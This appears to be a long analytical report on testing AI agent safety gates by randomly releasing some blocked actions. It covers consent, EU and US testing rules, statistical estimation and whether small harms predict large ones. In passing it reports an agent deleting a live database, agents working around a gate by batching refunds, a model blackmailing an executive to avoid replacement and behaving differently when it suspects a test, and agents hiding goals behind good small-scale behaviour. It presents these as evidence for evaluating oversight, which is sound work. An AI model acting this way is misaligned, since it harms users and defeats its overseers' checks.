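> The test runs from 1 January to 30 June. You can say no, or leave at any time, and your service will stay the same. We will publish the results, including what went wrong. If you have questions, call us and ask for the person who runs the test.
>
> Do you want to take part? Yes / No

The notice states that the company may misjudge an action, because a customer who hears only about the $200 cap would think it was a guarantee. It also gives the release probability, which helps people judge the risk and is little use to a fraudster. It leaves out how the gate recognises suspicious actions, because attackers could use that information.

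The company should try the notice on a few dozen people first and ask them what they have agreed to. If many of them think the company will check with them before each action, the wording is not clear enough.

### European rules on testing with people

The European Union's AI Act has a procedure for testing AI systems on the public, but few pass-through holdouts would fall under it. Article 60 lets a developer test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before putting it on the market or into service. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. An agent that buys office supplies and handles refunds almost certainly isn't high-risk, and most holdouts would involve agents already in use.

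Under the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, such testing must also be temporary and meant to check whether a system meets the Act's requirements, whereas a holdout is meant to find out what a gate's blocks prevent. A company could still come under Article 60 if, for example, it tested the gate on a recruitment agent before launch.

That company would have to meet many conditions, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 60 Testing of High-Risk AI Systems in Real World Conditions* reproduces in full. It would have to submit a plan to the national authority, and the plan would normally count as approved if the authority did not reply within 30 days. The test could last up to six months and be extended once by up to six more. Qualified people would have to oversee it, and participants could withdraw at any time without giving a reason. The company would have to report serious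 incidents and suspend the test if it could not reduce the danger immediately.

Participants must also give informed consent, except in some law enforcement tests. Under *Article 61* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), the developer must first explain the test's purpose, its conditions and expected length, and any inconvenience. It must also tell people that they can refuse or withdraw, how to ask for a decision to be reversed, and whom to contact. Each participant gets a dated copy of the consent. The draft notice above covers nearly all of this.

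Article 60 also requires that someone be able to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations or decisions. This is narrower than requiring that someone be able to undo the consequences. A recruiter can reverse an agent's decision to reject an applicant, but the applicant gains little if somebody else has already started the job.

The Act makes the developer liable for damage under existing European and national law, so in some cases an injured person might still have to prove fault. With a make-whole commitment, they would not have to.

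The rules have applied since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. Shortly before that, the European Union widened them through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. Article 60 now also covers AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices and toys. A new Article 60a lets member states allow tests of AI in another group of products, including cars, aircraft and machinery, which the amendments moved into that group.

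National rules under Article 60a must include the conditions on consent, oversight, withdrawal and liability, but the list omits the reversibility condition. The amendments do not explain why. The reason may be that nobody can undo a car's braking. This omission is a poor precedent for a pass-through holdout, because the deployer can exclude irreversible actions.

### American rules on testing with people

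The main US rules on research with people, known as the Common Rule, apply to research that a participating federal department or agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, according to the Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018). They don't normally cover a company testing its own agent with its own money. Maryland is an exception, because its state law extends the federal standards to research with people whoever pays for it.

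The rules do not necessarily apply when a company works with a university. In the Facebook study, two of the three researchers had links to Cornell University. Cornell's ethics board decided that it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment and the Cornell researchers had worked only with the results.

The rules also define research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company that uses the results only to adjust its own gate could argue that it isn't doing research, but a company that publishes them has a weaker argument. This unfortunately gives companies a reason not to publish, even though publication is one of the better reasons to run the test.

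Even where the rules do not apply, they are a useful standard. An ethics board may waive consent if a study meets five conditions, which the Code of Federal Regulations (2019) sets out:

- The study involves no more than minimal risk.
- The researchers could not practicably do it without the waiver.
- If it uses identifiable information, they could not practicably use anonymous information instead.
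- The waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare.
- Where appropriate, the researchers will give participants more information afterwards.

Minimal risk means the probability and size of the expected harm are no greater than people ordinarily face in daily life or routine examinations. A mistaken $120 refund that the company quickly corrects would probably qualify, since ordinary shops make similar mistakes. A test that risked customers' medical records or rent money would not qualify.

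The second condition is harder to meet, because the example company could easily ask its customers for consent at sign-up. Telling them about the programme but not the draw would avoid most of the distortion that asking might cause in the results. An ethics board should therefore refuse to waive consent for customers.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates clinical investigations of drugs and medical devices even when they are privately funded. The FDA's *Institutional Review Board Waiver or Alteration of Informed Consent* (2023) changed the agency's rules on waiving consent in minimal-risk investigations. Those rules might apply to a company testing a medical agent but would not apply to a retailer.

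### People who never saw the notice

The example company lets its customers refuse to take part but never asks its suppliers. Suppose the agent orders $150 of printer paper from a small shop, the gate flags the order because the shop is unfamiliar, and the draw releases it. The shop ships the paper and then has to take it back. The company gets a refund, but the shop loses an hour's work and perhaps a sale to another customer.

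The recipient of an email is in a similar position, but the eligibility rules already exclude sent messages from the test. Orders are harder to handle because they can pass all the rules.

It is unclear whether the law counts third parties affected by a test as participants. The AI Act defines a test subject as a person who "participates" in the testing, which may not describe a shopkeeper who merely receives an order. The Common Rule's definition is broader in one respect. It covers any living individual if a researcher obtains information about them by interacting with them or intervening in their environment, and then uses that information. A sole trader whose losses the company records might qualify, but a large supplier would not, because it isn't an individual.

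The shop offers returns to every customer, so it has arguably agreed to accept those caused by an occasional mistake. That argument is less convincing when a company places orders knowing that its own gate has flagged them and that some will probably come back. If the company released 100 orders a month and returned ten, the returns would hardly matter if they were spread over ten large suppliers, but they might if they all went to one small shop.

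The company can ask its regular suppliers to agree to the test in their contracts, in return for a fixed payment for each returned order. It can also state on every order the agent places that an AI agent placed it, that the company will pay for any mistake, and whom to call. Because this notice would appear on all the agent's orders, it would not reveal which ones were part of the test.

For the rest, the company could adapt the two-step message from the British test of financial advice. The agent's order would ask the supplier not to pack anything until a person confirmed the order the next day. This would protect the supplier well, but the company would learn only what the agent had tried to buy, not what would have happened if the order had gone through.

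A stricter limit is probably the best protection for outsiders who have not agreed to the test. The company could release an action only if the worst plausible harm to any of them is a minor inconvenience, worth perhaps $20, and it could pay them without waiting for a claim. Under this limit, the paper order would stay blocked unless the shop had agreed to take part. The test would then consist mostly of refunds to customers who had agreed and orders from suppliers who had agreed.

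## What a capped sample can estimate

The example company now releases about 240 actions a month and records the outcome of each. These outcomes are enough for a fair estimate of how much harm the gate prevents among the 12,000 eligible actions. They provide no direct evidence about the 8,000 excluded actions, which may account for most of the potential loss. For simplicity, the figures below assume that every customer has agreed to take part.

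### The harm a gate prevents

For eligible actions, the quantity to estimate is:

harm rate if released − harm rate if blocked

Both rates refer to the same 12,000 actions. The company either releases or blocks each action, so it can never see both outcomes. Labrecque (2026), in *How do causal assumptions work?*, explains how randomisation solves this problem. If chance alone decides which actions run, the released and blocked groups are alike on average, so each group shows what would have happened to the other.

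The second rate is there because a blocked agent keeps working. An agent that can't refund an order might send a replacement to an old address instead. The block itself can also do harm, for example if a customer has to wait a week for a refund they were owed.

These effects can be large. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a sandbox and counted a run as harmful if it broke a set policy. Without a gate, about 34% of runs were harmful. The researchers also tested two gates that refused risky commands but let the agent try again. If every refusal had ended the run, the share of harmful runs would have fallen to 24% under the first gate and 10% under the second, stricter one. In live runs, it fell only to 29% and 16.5%.

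Assuming that no harm follows a block would have overstated the first gate's benefit by about three quarters and the second's by about a third. The figures also imply that new harm followed the block in roughly three in ten of the runs that the first gate interrupted, even though the agents were not trying to evade the gates.

The company needs to define harm to include damage it later repairs, such as the loss from a refund sent to the wrong person. The log should record when each harm happened, so that nobody counts harm from before the draw. In one of Zhao and colleagues' tests, leaving out the timing raised the highest harm rate they could not rule out from 6.4% to 15.9%.

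The estimate applies to actions that someone checks within a few days and reverses if necessary. If the company later changed the gate to allow these actions without the checks, some mistakes would last longer and do more harm. Labrecque calls the relevant assumption consistency, meaning that the treatment people received must match the one the researcher wants to draw conclusions about.

### Thirty harmful actions in 240

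Suppose 30 of the 240 released actions prove harmful, or 12.5%. A 95% interval, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time, is:

0.125 ± 1.96 × √(0.125 × 0.875 ÷ 240) ≈ 0.083 to 0.167

The true rate is therefore probably between 8% and 17%. If the company released all 12,000 eligible actions, it could expect about 1,000 to 2,000 harms a month, with 1,500 as the best estimate. By that estimate, the gate also blocks about 10,500 harmless actions a month.

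To estimate the second rate, the company has people follow up a random 240 of the blocked eligible actions. Suppose six of these cases (2.5%) still end in harm. The gate then prevents:

12,000 × (12.5% − 2.5%) = 1,200 harms a month

The interval for this net figure is about 650 to 1,750. Following up all 11,760 blocked actions would only narrow it to about 700 to 1,700, because most of the uncertainty comes from the small number of releases. Running the test for longer would help more. Six months would produce 1,440 releases, and if 12.5% of them were harmful, the estimate for releasing everything would narrow to about 1,300 to 1,700 harms a month. This assumes the agent, the gate and the customers' requests stay much the same throughout.

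These intervals also assume the outcomes are independent. If the 240 actions came from 60 customers, and each customer's four actions always succeeded or failed together, the company would have only 60 independent observations and the interval would be twice as wide. If it released some kinds of action more often than others, it would have to weight each result by one divided by its release probability.

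### If no harm appears

A month with no harmful releases would be encouraging but would not show that the actions are safe. If the true harm rate were 1.25%, the chance of seeing no harm in 240 releases would still be about 5% (0.9875²⁴⁰).

Under the rule of three, if an event never occurs in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of methods in drug safety, describes how researchers use the rule when a suspected side effect doesn't appear in a trial. For the example company, the limit is 3/240, or 1.25%, which is equivalent to 150 harms a month among the 12,000 eligible actions.

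Ruling out rarer harm takes far longer. The company would need 3,000 harmless releases to show that the rate of harm is probably below one in 1,000, which would take more than a year of testing. Showing that it is probably below one in 10,000 would take over ten years.

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly and for how long the researchers looked for harm. If the company's checks catch only 70% of harms, the limit rises from 1.25% to about 1.8%, or roughly 210 harms a month.

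### Harm that surfaces late

Some harms surface late, so every count is too low at first. Suppose the company publishes its result of 30 harms, and ten more surface over the next two months. The true rate was 40 in 240, or 16.7%, so the estimate for all eligible actions should have been 2,000 harms a month instead of 1,500.

Records of cyber attacks have the same problem. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) found an apparent drop in publicly reported incidents at the end of 2024, because many incidents had not yet reached the main dataset. A service that tracks current reports of attacks showed more than 3,500 incidents in the last quarter of that year, and the drop disappeared.

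The company could follow every action for a fixed period, say 90 days, and count a released action in the results only after its 90 days are up. It should follow blocked actions for just as long and check them just as carefully. Otherwise it would miss more of the harm that follows a block than of the harm that follows a release, and the gate would look better than it is.

### Actions with no chance of release

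The company can use randomisation to estimate outcomes only for types of action with a release probability above zero and below one, a condition statisticians call overlap, or positivity. The eligible actions meet this condition, with a release probability of 2%. Excluded actions, and actions for customers who refuse to take part, have a release probability of zero, so the company cannot learn their outcomes however many eligible actions it releases.

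A summary figure can easily hide this gap. Labrecque imagines a study of a prenatal programme used only at some specialist hospitals. A standard regression finds no effect. Readers might conclude that the programme works nowhere, although the result comes entirely from the specialist hospitals. If the company reported that "12.5% of flagged actions are harmful", it would make a similar mistake, because the figure covers only 12,000 of the 20,000.

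*Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026) proposes restoring overlap by sampling a gate's blocked actions at a known rate. A pass-through holdout does this for eligible actions, but its safety rules exclude the rest, which still lack overlap.

Some decisions don't depend on the missing outcomes. Suppose the company is considering letting through all refunds under $50. The 8,000 excluded actions stay blocked under both the old and new rules, so their outcomes don't affect the comparison. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) applies similar reasoning to agents' choice of tools, where the difference between two policies can be easier to establish than the value of either.

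### Worst-case bounds

The company might still want to know how much harm all 20,000 flagged actions would do. Without further assumptions, it can only give a range. The 8,000 excluded actions could hold anywhere from 0 to 8,000 harms, so the total is:

- at least 1,500 + 0 = 1,500 harms a month
- at most 1,500 + 8,000 = 9,500 harms a month

That is 7.5% to 47.5% of all flagged actions. The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the actions are excluded. Sampling error in the estimate of 1,500 widens the range to between about 1,000 and 10,000 harms.

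The range for the harm the gate prevents is slightly different, because the company can see what happens after it blocks an excluded action. If 2.5% of those cases also end in harm, that makes 200 harms. The gate's net effect on excluded actions is then between causing 200 harms and preventing 7,800. Adding the 1,200 it prevents among eligible actions gives a total of 1,000 to 9,000 harms prevented.

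This approach comes largely from the economist Charles Manski. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), he distinguishes statistical imprecision, which shrinks as the sample grows, from identification problems, which remain at any sample size. If the company released every eligible action, it would know the 1,500 almost exactly, but its range would still be 8,000 harms wide. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) similarly estimates the part the data can reveal, bounds the rest and adds the two.

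There is good reason to doubt that the excluded actions fail at the same 12.5% rate, because the company excluded them for being larger or harder to undo. Assuming the same rate would add 1,000 harms, for a total of 2,500. Statisticians call this assuming that the data are missing at random. Manski considers the assumption rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, and calls conclusions that rest on untenable assumptions of this kind "wishful extrapolation".

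In 1954, William Cochran and two colleagues suggested worst-case calculations like these for surveys in which some people don't reply, but by 1977 Cochran thought the resulting ranges were too wide to be useful. Manski responds to this problem by starting with the range that the evidence supports and showing how much each extra assumption narrows it. For instance, if the company had good reason to believe that at most half of the excluded actions were harmful, the maximum would fall from 9,500 to 5,500.

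Even the maximum of 9,500 harms understates the problem, because it counts a $20 mistake and a $2 million mistake equally. The dollar cost of the excluded actions has no obvious upper limit.

### Why a few large losses matter so much

A cap that excludes very few harmful actions can still exclude much of the loss. This can happen when losses follow a Pareto distribution, a common model for losses that are mostly small but occasionally enormous. The chance that a loss exceeds *x* is then (*m*/*x*)^*a*, where *m* is the smallest possible loss and *a* is the tail exponent. A lower *a* makes very large losses more common.

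When *a* is above 1, the average loss is *am*/(*a* − 1). The share of the expected loss that comes from losses above a cap *c* is:

(*m*/*c*)^(*a* − 1)

Suppose harmful actions cost at least $10 each and the cap is $500. With *a* = 1.2, only 0.9% of harmful actions exceed the cap, but they account for 46% of the expected loss.

| Tail exponent *a* | Harmful actions above $500 | Expected loss above $500 | Average loss below the cap | Average of all losses |
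| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0.04% | 2% | $20 | $20 |
| 1.5 | 0.3% | 14% | $26 | $30 |
| 1.2 | 0.9% | 46% | $33 | $60 |
| 1.1 | 1.4% | 68% | $36 | $110 |
| 1 | 2% | Approaches 100% | $40 | Infinite |

The company would see only the average of losses below the cap. As *a* falls from 1.5 to 1, that average rises from $26 to $40, while the true average rises from $30 to infinity. A modest, reassuring test result is therefore compatible with very different total losses.

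Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, accept that real losses are finite but argue that infinite-mean models can still fit the available data best. In practice, an infinite mean suggests that the average of past losses may never settle down, because each new record loss can raise it sharply. The expected loss then depends mostly on how large the biggest possible loss is.

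Published estimates suggest that low exponents are common. Chen and Wang report exponents of 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses, which come from failures of processes, people and systems and from outside events. Six of the eight business lines in that data had exponents below 1. For cyber losses, they report exponents of 0.6 to 0.7.

A newer analysis of cyber insurance claims gives a similar figure. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, identified more than 150 incidents that each hit several organisations. Incidents ten times as large were only about 5.5 times as rare, which corresponds to an *a* of 0.74. If that pattern holds, each tenfold range of sizes adds more to the total than the range below it. But the researchers measured size by the number of victims, not dollars, and could not rule out a lognormal distribution,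 which has a finite average.

Other evidence suggests somewhat thinner tails. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (Bundi, 2026) covers 1,075 losses in decentralised finance (financial services that run as software on blockchains). The median loss was $0.5 million, the average was $8.8 million and the largest was $624 million. In the four main sectors, the estimates correspond to an *a* of about 1.3 to 1.6, so the average is finite.

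However, a single loss can change these estimates a lot. Removing the largest loss from the lending sector data raises *a* from about 1.3 to 2.9. With a $10 minimum and a $500 cap, that change would cut the share of loss above the cap from 27% to less than 0.1%. A company that has deliberately excluded large losses will find the tail even harder to estimate than experts who have records of real disasters.

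All these datasets record losses to whole organisations, often from attacks, so losses from single agent actions may follow a different pattern. The size of the order limits most mistaken refunds, so losses from them probably have a thin tail. Losses from an agent that can change live databases or customer records may be closer to the cyber figures.

### The cost of a tighter cap

A lower cap protects people better but excludes more actions. The figures below assume that 2% of eligible actions run, 12.5% of those prove harmful and *a* is 1.2. The numbers of eligible actions for the $500 and $50 caps are invented.

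| Cap per action | Eligible actions | Excluded actions | Releases a month | 95% interval for the harm rate | Expected loss above the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $500 | 16,000 | 4,000 | 320 | 9% to 16% | 46% |
| $200 | 12,000 | 8,000 | 240 | 8% to 17% | 55% |
| $50 | 3,200 | 16,800 | 64 | 4% to 21% | 72% |

The scorer has to estimate the worst plausible harm in advance, so it excludes many actions that would have turned out fine along with the few that would have caused a large loss.

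The company can recover the lost precision by releasing actions more often. With a $50 cap, its $50,000 loss budget would cover 1,000 releases a month, enough to narrow the interval to about 10% to 15%. Each customer who took part would have more of their blocked actions released. The company could still estimate the harm rate for only 3,200 of its 20,000 flagged actions, and nearly three quarters of the expected loss would come from harms larger than the test allows.

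## Whether small harms predict irreversible ones

The example company has no outcomes for the 8,000 flagged actions it excludes each month, because it never releases them. It may still hope to learn about them from the small, reversible actions it does release, an inference called "transfer" here. The simplest version assumes that the excluded actions would cause harm at the same rate as the released ones.

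Research on workplace accidents gives some support to the idea that frequent small harms help identify riskier operations. There is much less support for using the rate of harm from small actions to estimate the rate from irreversible ones.

### The argument for transfer

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Small and large harms have the same causes.
2. The gate is equally accurate on small and large actions.
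3. The agent behaves the same way whatever is at stake.
4. Users and attackers also behave the same way whatever is at stake.
5. Therefore, large flagged actions are harmful about as often as small ones.

Even if the gate is equally accurate on small and large actions, the harm rate among flagged actions can differ, because it also depends on the share of actions reaching the gate that are dangerous. With the error rates from Anthropic's March test, only about one in six flags on small actions is right if one small action in 1,000 is dangerous. If five in 1,000 large actions are dangerous, about 51% of the same gate's flags on them are right. A company that applied the small-action figure to large actions would then underestimate the harm rate among flagged large actions by a factor of three. The premises about causes, agents and people are meant to rule out such a difference between small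 and large actions.

Even a correct estimate of how often the excluded actions cause harm would not show the total harm, since a few enormous losses could make up most of it.

### Whether small and large harms share causes

The same mistake can do a little harm or a lot, depending on luck. An agent that guesses which computing job a user means might cancel an idle test or a month of somebody else's work. If most serious harms arise this way, small harms are a fair sample of what can go wrong.

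Other serious harms happen only under conditions that small harms don't require. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live database did so much damage because its access token was too broad and the backups were on the same storage volume. A company could study thousands of mistaken refunds without discovering either problem.

Safety researchers have argued about whether small harms predict irreversible ones since Herbert Heinrich published a ratio in the 1930s that became known as the accident pyramid or safety triangle. For every major injury, he counted 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents with no injury. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* reports that his figures covered 550,000 accidents, of which 1,666 caused major or fatal injuries and 48,334 caused minor ones. Many safety managers concluded that preventing minor accidents would prevent deaths in proportion.

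Yorio and Moore (2018), in *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle*, describe two main criticisms of the triangle. Heinrich's original data are not available, so nobody can check the ratio. Minor and major accidents may also have different causes, so preventing one kind may do little to prevent the other. Studies have reached conflicting results on whether the causes differ.

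### A test on 27,000 mines

US mines have to report accidents to a federal regulator, so researchers can follow each mine over time. *Heinrich Revisited* (Moore, Yorio and colleagues, 2020) used records from 27,466 mines between 2000 and 2012 to test whether a mine's lesser incidents in one year predicted a fatal event in the next. The sample included 668 fatal events.

Each additional permanently disabling injury at a mine multiplied the probability of a fatal event the following year by 6.63. But large mines have more workers and therefore more accidents of every kind, and adjusting for hours worked reduced the multiplier to 1.37. Each near miss raised the probability by 8% before the adjustment and 2% after it. Less serious injuries had no statistically significant effect after the adjustment.

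The adjustment may remove too much, because longer hours can also cause the less serious incidents. Moore and colleagues therefore treat the two sets of results as upper and lower limits.

Counting lost working days gave a clearer pattern. After adjusting for hours worked, mines that lost more than 100 days to injuries in a year were 2.69 times as likely to have a fatal event the next year as mines that lost none. Mines that lost between one and 16 days were no more likely to have one than mines that lost none. The researchers chose these groupings after trying others, so the pattern may look clearer than it would in new data.

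The most common causes also changed with severity. The table gives each cause's share of incidents at three levels.

| Cause | Near misses | Injuries with lost or restricted days | Deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Powered haulage, such as trucks and conveyors | 0.4% | 10.0% | 28.9% |
| Machinery | Outside the top ten | 11.3% | 18.8% |
| Slips and falls | Outside the top ten | 24.7% | 9.8% |
| Roof falls | 73.2% | 3.4% | 8.8% |
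| Handling materials | Outside the top ten | 33.7% | Outside the top ten |

A manager who used near misses to set priorities would have concentrated on roof falls, though haulage killed more than three times as many miners. The reporting rules explain some of the mismatch. Mines had to report certain events even if nobody was hurt, including unplanned roof falls and hoisting equipment failures, but they did not have to report a truck narrowly missing a worker. A pass-through holdout has a similar limitation, because its eligibility rules determine which harms the company can observe.

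The mining study supports using small harms to compare operations. If one version of an agent causes twice as many small harms as another in the same work, the company has some reason to trust the first less with large actions. But the study doesn't show how to convert a rate of small harms into a rate of disasters.

### Texas City

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a unit after maintenance. They pumped flammable liquid into a tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while an instrument wrongly showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed and burst from a vent stack, and the vapour caught fire. The explosions and fires killed 15 people and injured 180, according to the *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007) by the CSB, the US agency that investigates industrial chemical accidents.

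The BP Texas City refinery had a very low rate of personal injuries before its 2005 explosion. The contract workers in trailers near the unit that exploded had just come back from a lunch celebrating that record, according to EHS Today's *CSB Critical Lessons from 2005 BP Texas City Refinery Explosion Ignored*.

The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), chaired by the former US Secretary of State James Baker, later examined safety at BP's American refineries. It distinguished personal hazards, such as slips and falls, from process hazards, such as leaks, corrosion and excess pressure. Personal hazards usually hurt one worker at a time, while process hazards can cause explosions. BP had mistaken an improving injury rate for evidence that it was managing process hazards well.

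The same stack had already released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and most restarts of the unit had produced high liquid levels in the tower. Neither BP nor Amoco, the previous owner, investigated these events. So some lesser incidents were warnings of the disaster, but they involved the same equipment and the same kind of failure.

This suggests sorting an agent's small harms by how they happened. A mistaken $120 refund is some evidence about the risk of a mistaken $120,000 refund if both would come from misreading the customer's request, but it is almost no evidence about whether an agent could delete the backups.

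### When suppressing a warning sign causes deaths

Suppressing a warning sign can fail to prevent the harm it predicts, even when the sign is reliable. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s, many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed the extra beats, expecting them to prevent deaths.

In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), researchers randomly assigned 1,498 patients whose extra heartbeats had been successfully suppressed by drugs to a placebo or one of two drugs, encainide and flecainide. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%). The drugs had suppressed the extra beats, which were a warning sign, but made fatal heart rhythms more likely.

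A deployer could make a similar mistake by adjusting its gate or agent to minimise the small harms it observes. Suppose the gate starts blocking individual refunds more often, and the agent responds by combining 50 refunds in one request. Small mistakes would become less frequent, but each remaining mistake could affect 50 customers. The deployer should therefore check whether larger harms have increased before treating a drop in small ones as progress.

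### Whether the gate is equally accurate

The best reason to expect similar accuracy on small and large actions is that the same classifier evaluates both and checks for many of the same warning signs, such as a vague request or a change the user never mentioned.

Gates are usually built to be stricter about serious harm. Anthropic designed auto mode's classifier to catch actions that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment, and never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets to an outside address. A gate with rules like these may catch more of the dangerous large actions but also block more of the harmless ones. Its flags on large actions could therefore be right more or less often than its flags on small ones.

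The published detection rates can't settle whether small harms predict irreversible ones. In Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of clearly dangerous commands. It caught 83% of real cases of agents exceeding their authority, but there were only 52 of those cases, so the six-point difference is within the margin of error of about ten percentage points. The two tests also used different versions of the gate.

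Anthropic has also compared harm at different levels of severity. In May and June 2026, it examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using only those from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how explicitly the user had asked for the action and on how severe the harm was. On the severity scale, 0 was a fully reversible action in the user's own workspace, 7 was damage such as deleting rows from a live database, and 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company.

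Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained harm of severity 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This is suggestive, because a gate that prevented only minor accidents would probably not show an advantage at severity 7. But Anthropic did not assign people to the two modes at random. Auto mode was not yet the default, so users or their employers had chosen it. People working on live databases might have been more likely to keep manual approval, and their sessions would have contained serious harm more often in either mode.

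Looking only at flagged sessions can also make two equally safe modes look different. Suppose there were 10,000 sessions in each mode, and ten in each group involved serious unintended harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the share of flagged sessions that were harmful would be 6.3% in manual mode and 2.4% in auto mode, although the rate across all sessions was 0.1% in both.

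The gap between auto mode and manual approval appeared at every level of harm, but it may not have been the same size at each. Auto mode's figure for serious harm was 62% lower than manual approval's. If its figure for minor harm were only 20% lower, a company that studied minor harm would greatly underestimate the gate's value. Anthropic's article does not give the figures for the other levels.

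A better study would randomly assign consenting users to auto mode or human approval and grade a random sample of all their sessions. It still would not show what the blocked actions would have done.

Anthropic itself does not treat auto mode as equally suitable for everything. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

### Whether agents notice the stakes

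An agent cannot adjust its behaviour to stakes it doesn't know about. For example, an agent may delete a storage volume without knowing that it contains the only backup, and will presumably treat the volume as it would an unimportant file. This is probably the strongest argument for assuming that agents behave the same way whatever is at stake.

When models do know the stakes, their behaviour often changes. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered models a choice between a fixed sum and a gamble. The gamble had an equal chance of paying 50% more or 50% less than its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. They varied the fixed sum to find the amount at which each model was indifferent between the two.

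When the average payout was $10, Claude Opus 5 valued the gamble about 5% below that average, so it would accept roughly $9.50 instead of an even chance of $5 or $15. At an average of $10 million, the discount was about 15%. The discount rose from 10% to 24% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from zero to about 8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gemini 3.8 Flash's discounts were similar to Opus 5's. Two smaller models, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to risk-neutral throughout.

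In a separate experiment with small stakes, GPT-5.6 Sol's choices hardly changed when the researchers reworded the question or reordered the options. Someone who saw only that experiment might have wrongly concluded that the model always picks the option with the higher average payout.

Models also tended to be more cautious when the consequences were more concrete. In another experiment, Mikaelson and colleagues told models that their winnings would determine something else, such as a person's money or an AI system's computing power. Of the 20 reliable changes in behaviour, 18 were towards caution.

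If agents are also more careful with large real actions, the example company's results would overstate the danger of the excluded actions. But the gambles were hypothetical, and the researchers warn that their findings may not predict how an agent behaves when it has tools and a job to do.

Tests of broader behaviour are less reassuring. *ContextAdapt* (2026) compared models in matched high-stakes and low-stakes situations, and found that they acted appropriately 93.7% of the time when the stakes were high and 83.4% when they were low. The gap was more than 20 percentage points in 43 of 144 combinations of model, subject area and value, such as honesty or confidentiality. Behaviour was better at high stakes in 38 of those 43 combinations and worse in five.

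Some serious reversals don't show up in the averages. In one setting, ten of 12 models behaved less appropriately at high stakes, and Gemma 3 27B fell from 92.5% to 30.0%. A company that checked only small actions in that setting would have thought Gemma behaved well.

Models can even react to changes in numbers that should make no difference. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same factor changed one Grok model's cooperation by as much as 0.636, where 1 is presumably full cooperation. Like switching from dollars to cents, this scaling leaves the best strategy unchanged. Cooperation often moved in opposite directions across the five models, so a company could not apply one model's pattern to another.

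Two studies offer clues about why stakes affect a model's behavior. *Can You Trust an LLM with Your Life-Changing Decision?* (2025) describes a pattern of activity inside a model that is associated with high stakes. Strengthening this pattern made the model more cautious even about buying a laptop, while weakening it made the model's advice on major decisions more direct. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) suggests that subjects such as medicine trigger a model's safety training more strongly. It supports this with a couple of examples in which Claude Sonnet 4 put a user's safety ahead of what had pleased users before, but these cannot establish the cause.

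Some evidence points the other way. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance* (2026), people and models faced dilemmas about whether to respect somebody's autonomy. People chose autonomy in 54% of low-stakes cases and 46% of high-stakes ones. The newest models never chose it in about 80 trials at either level, while several older models had chosen it more often when the stakes were low. Newer models can therefore be more consistent across stakes, but a model that never chooses autonomy at low stakes can't choose it less often at high stakes.

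### Agents that suspect a test

An agent may also behave differently if it thinks it is in a test. In a 2025 experiment by Anthropic researchers, Claude Opus 4 handled e-mail for a fictional company and discovered that an executive planned to replace it. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in 6.5% of runs where it stated that it was in a test.

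In that comparison, the researchers did not control what the model believed, so the belief may not have caused the difference. A model that had already decided against blackmail might have been more likely to describe the situation as a test. Still, the gap is large enough to justify caution about results from artificial scenarios.

An advantage of a pass-through holdout is that the agent has less reason to suspect a test, unless it has read the company's notice about the programme. The requests come from real customers, and the released actions really happen.

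The harder case is an agent that pursues a goal of its own and knows that its actions are real. A $120 refund would probably not advance that goal, so the agent could handle thousands of refunds correctly and still misuse access to something valuable. Good behaviour on refunds would be weak evidence against such misuse, since an honest agent would handle them the same way.

### Whether users and attackers behave the same way

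Most people who use an agent are not thinking about its gate. They write vague requests because they are busy, and the same request can lead to a small mistake or a large one. Asked to "clean up old branches", an agent might delete an abandoned experiment or a colleague's unfinished work. For ordinary mistakes like these, the size of the harm may depend little on how the user behaved.

People seem to take more care over decisions that look important. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of plans. A plan is not necessarily riskier than a single action, and users may reject one because they want something different. But if people check large purchases more closely than small ones, fewer bad large purchases will reach the gate.

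The premise is less likely to hold for attacks, because attackers choose their targets. They have reason to put far more effort into an attack that could steal $100,000 than one that could steal $200. Serious attackers may therefore be behind few of the example company's eligible actions and many of the excluded ones.

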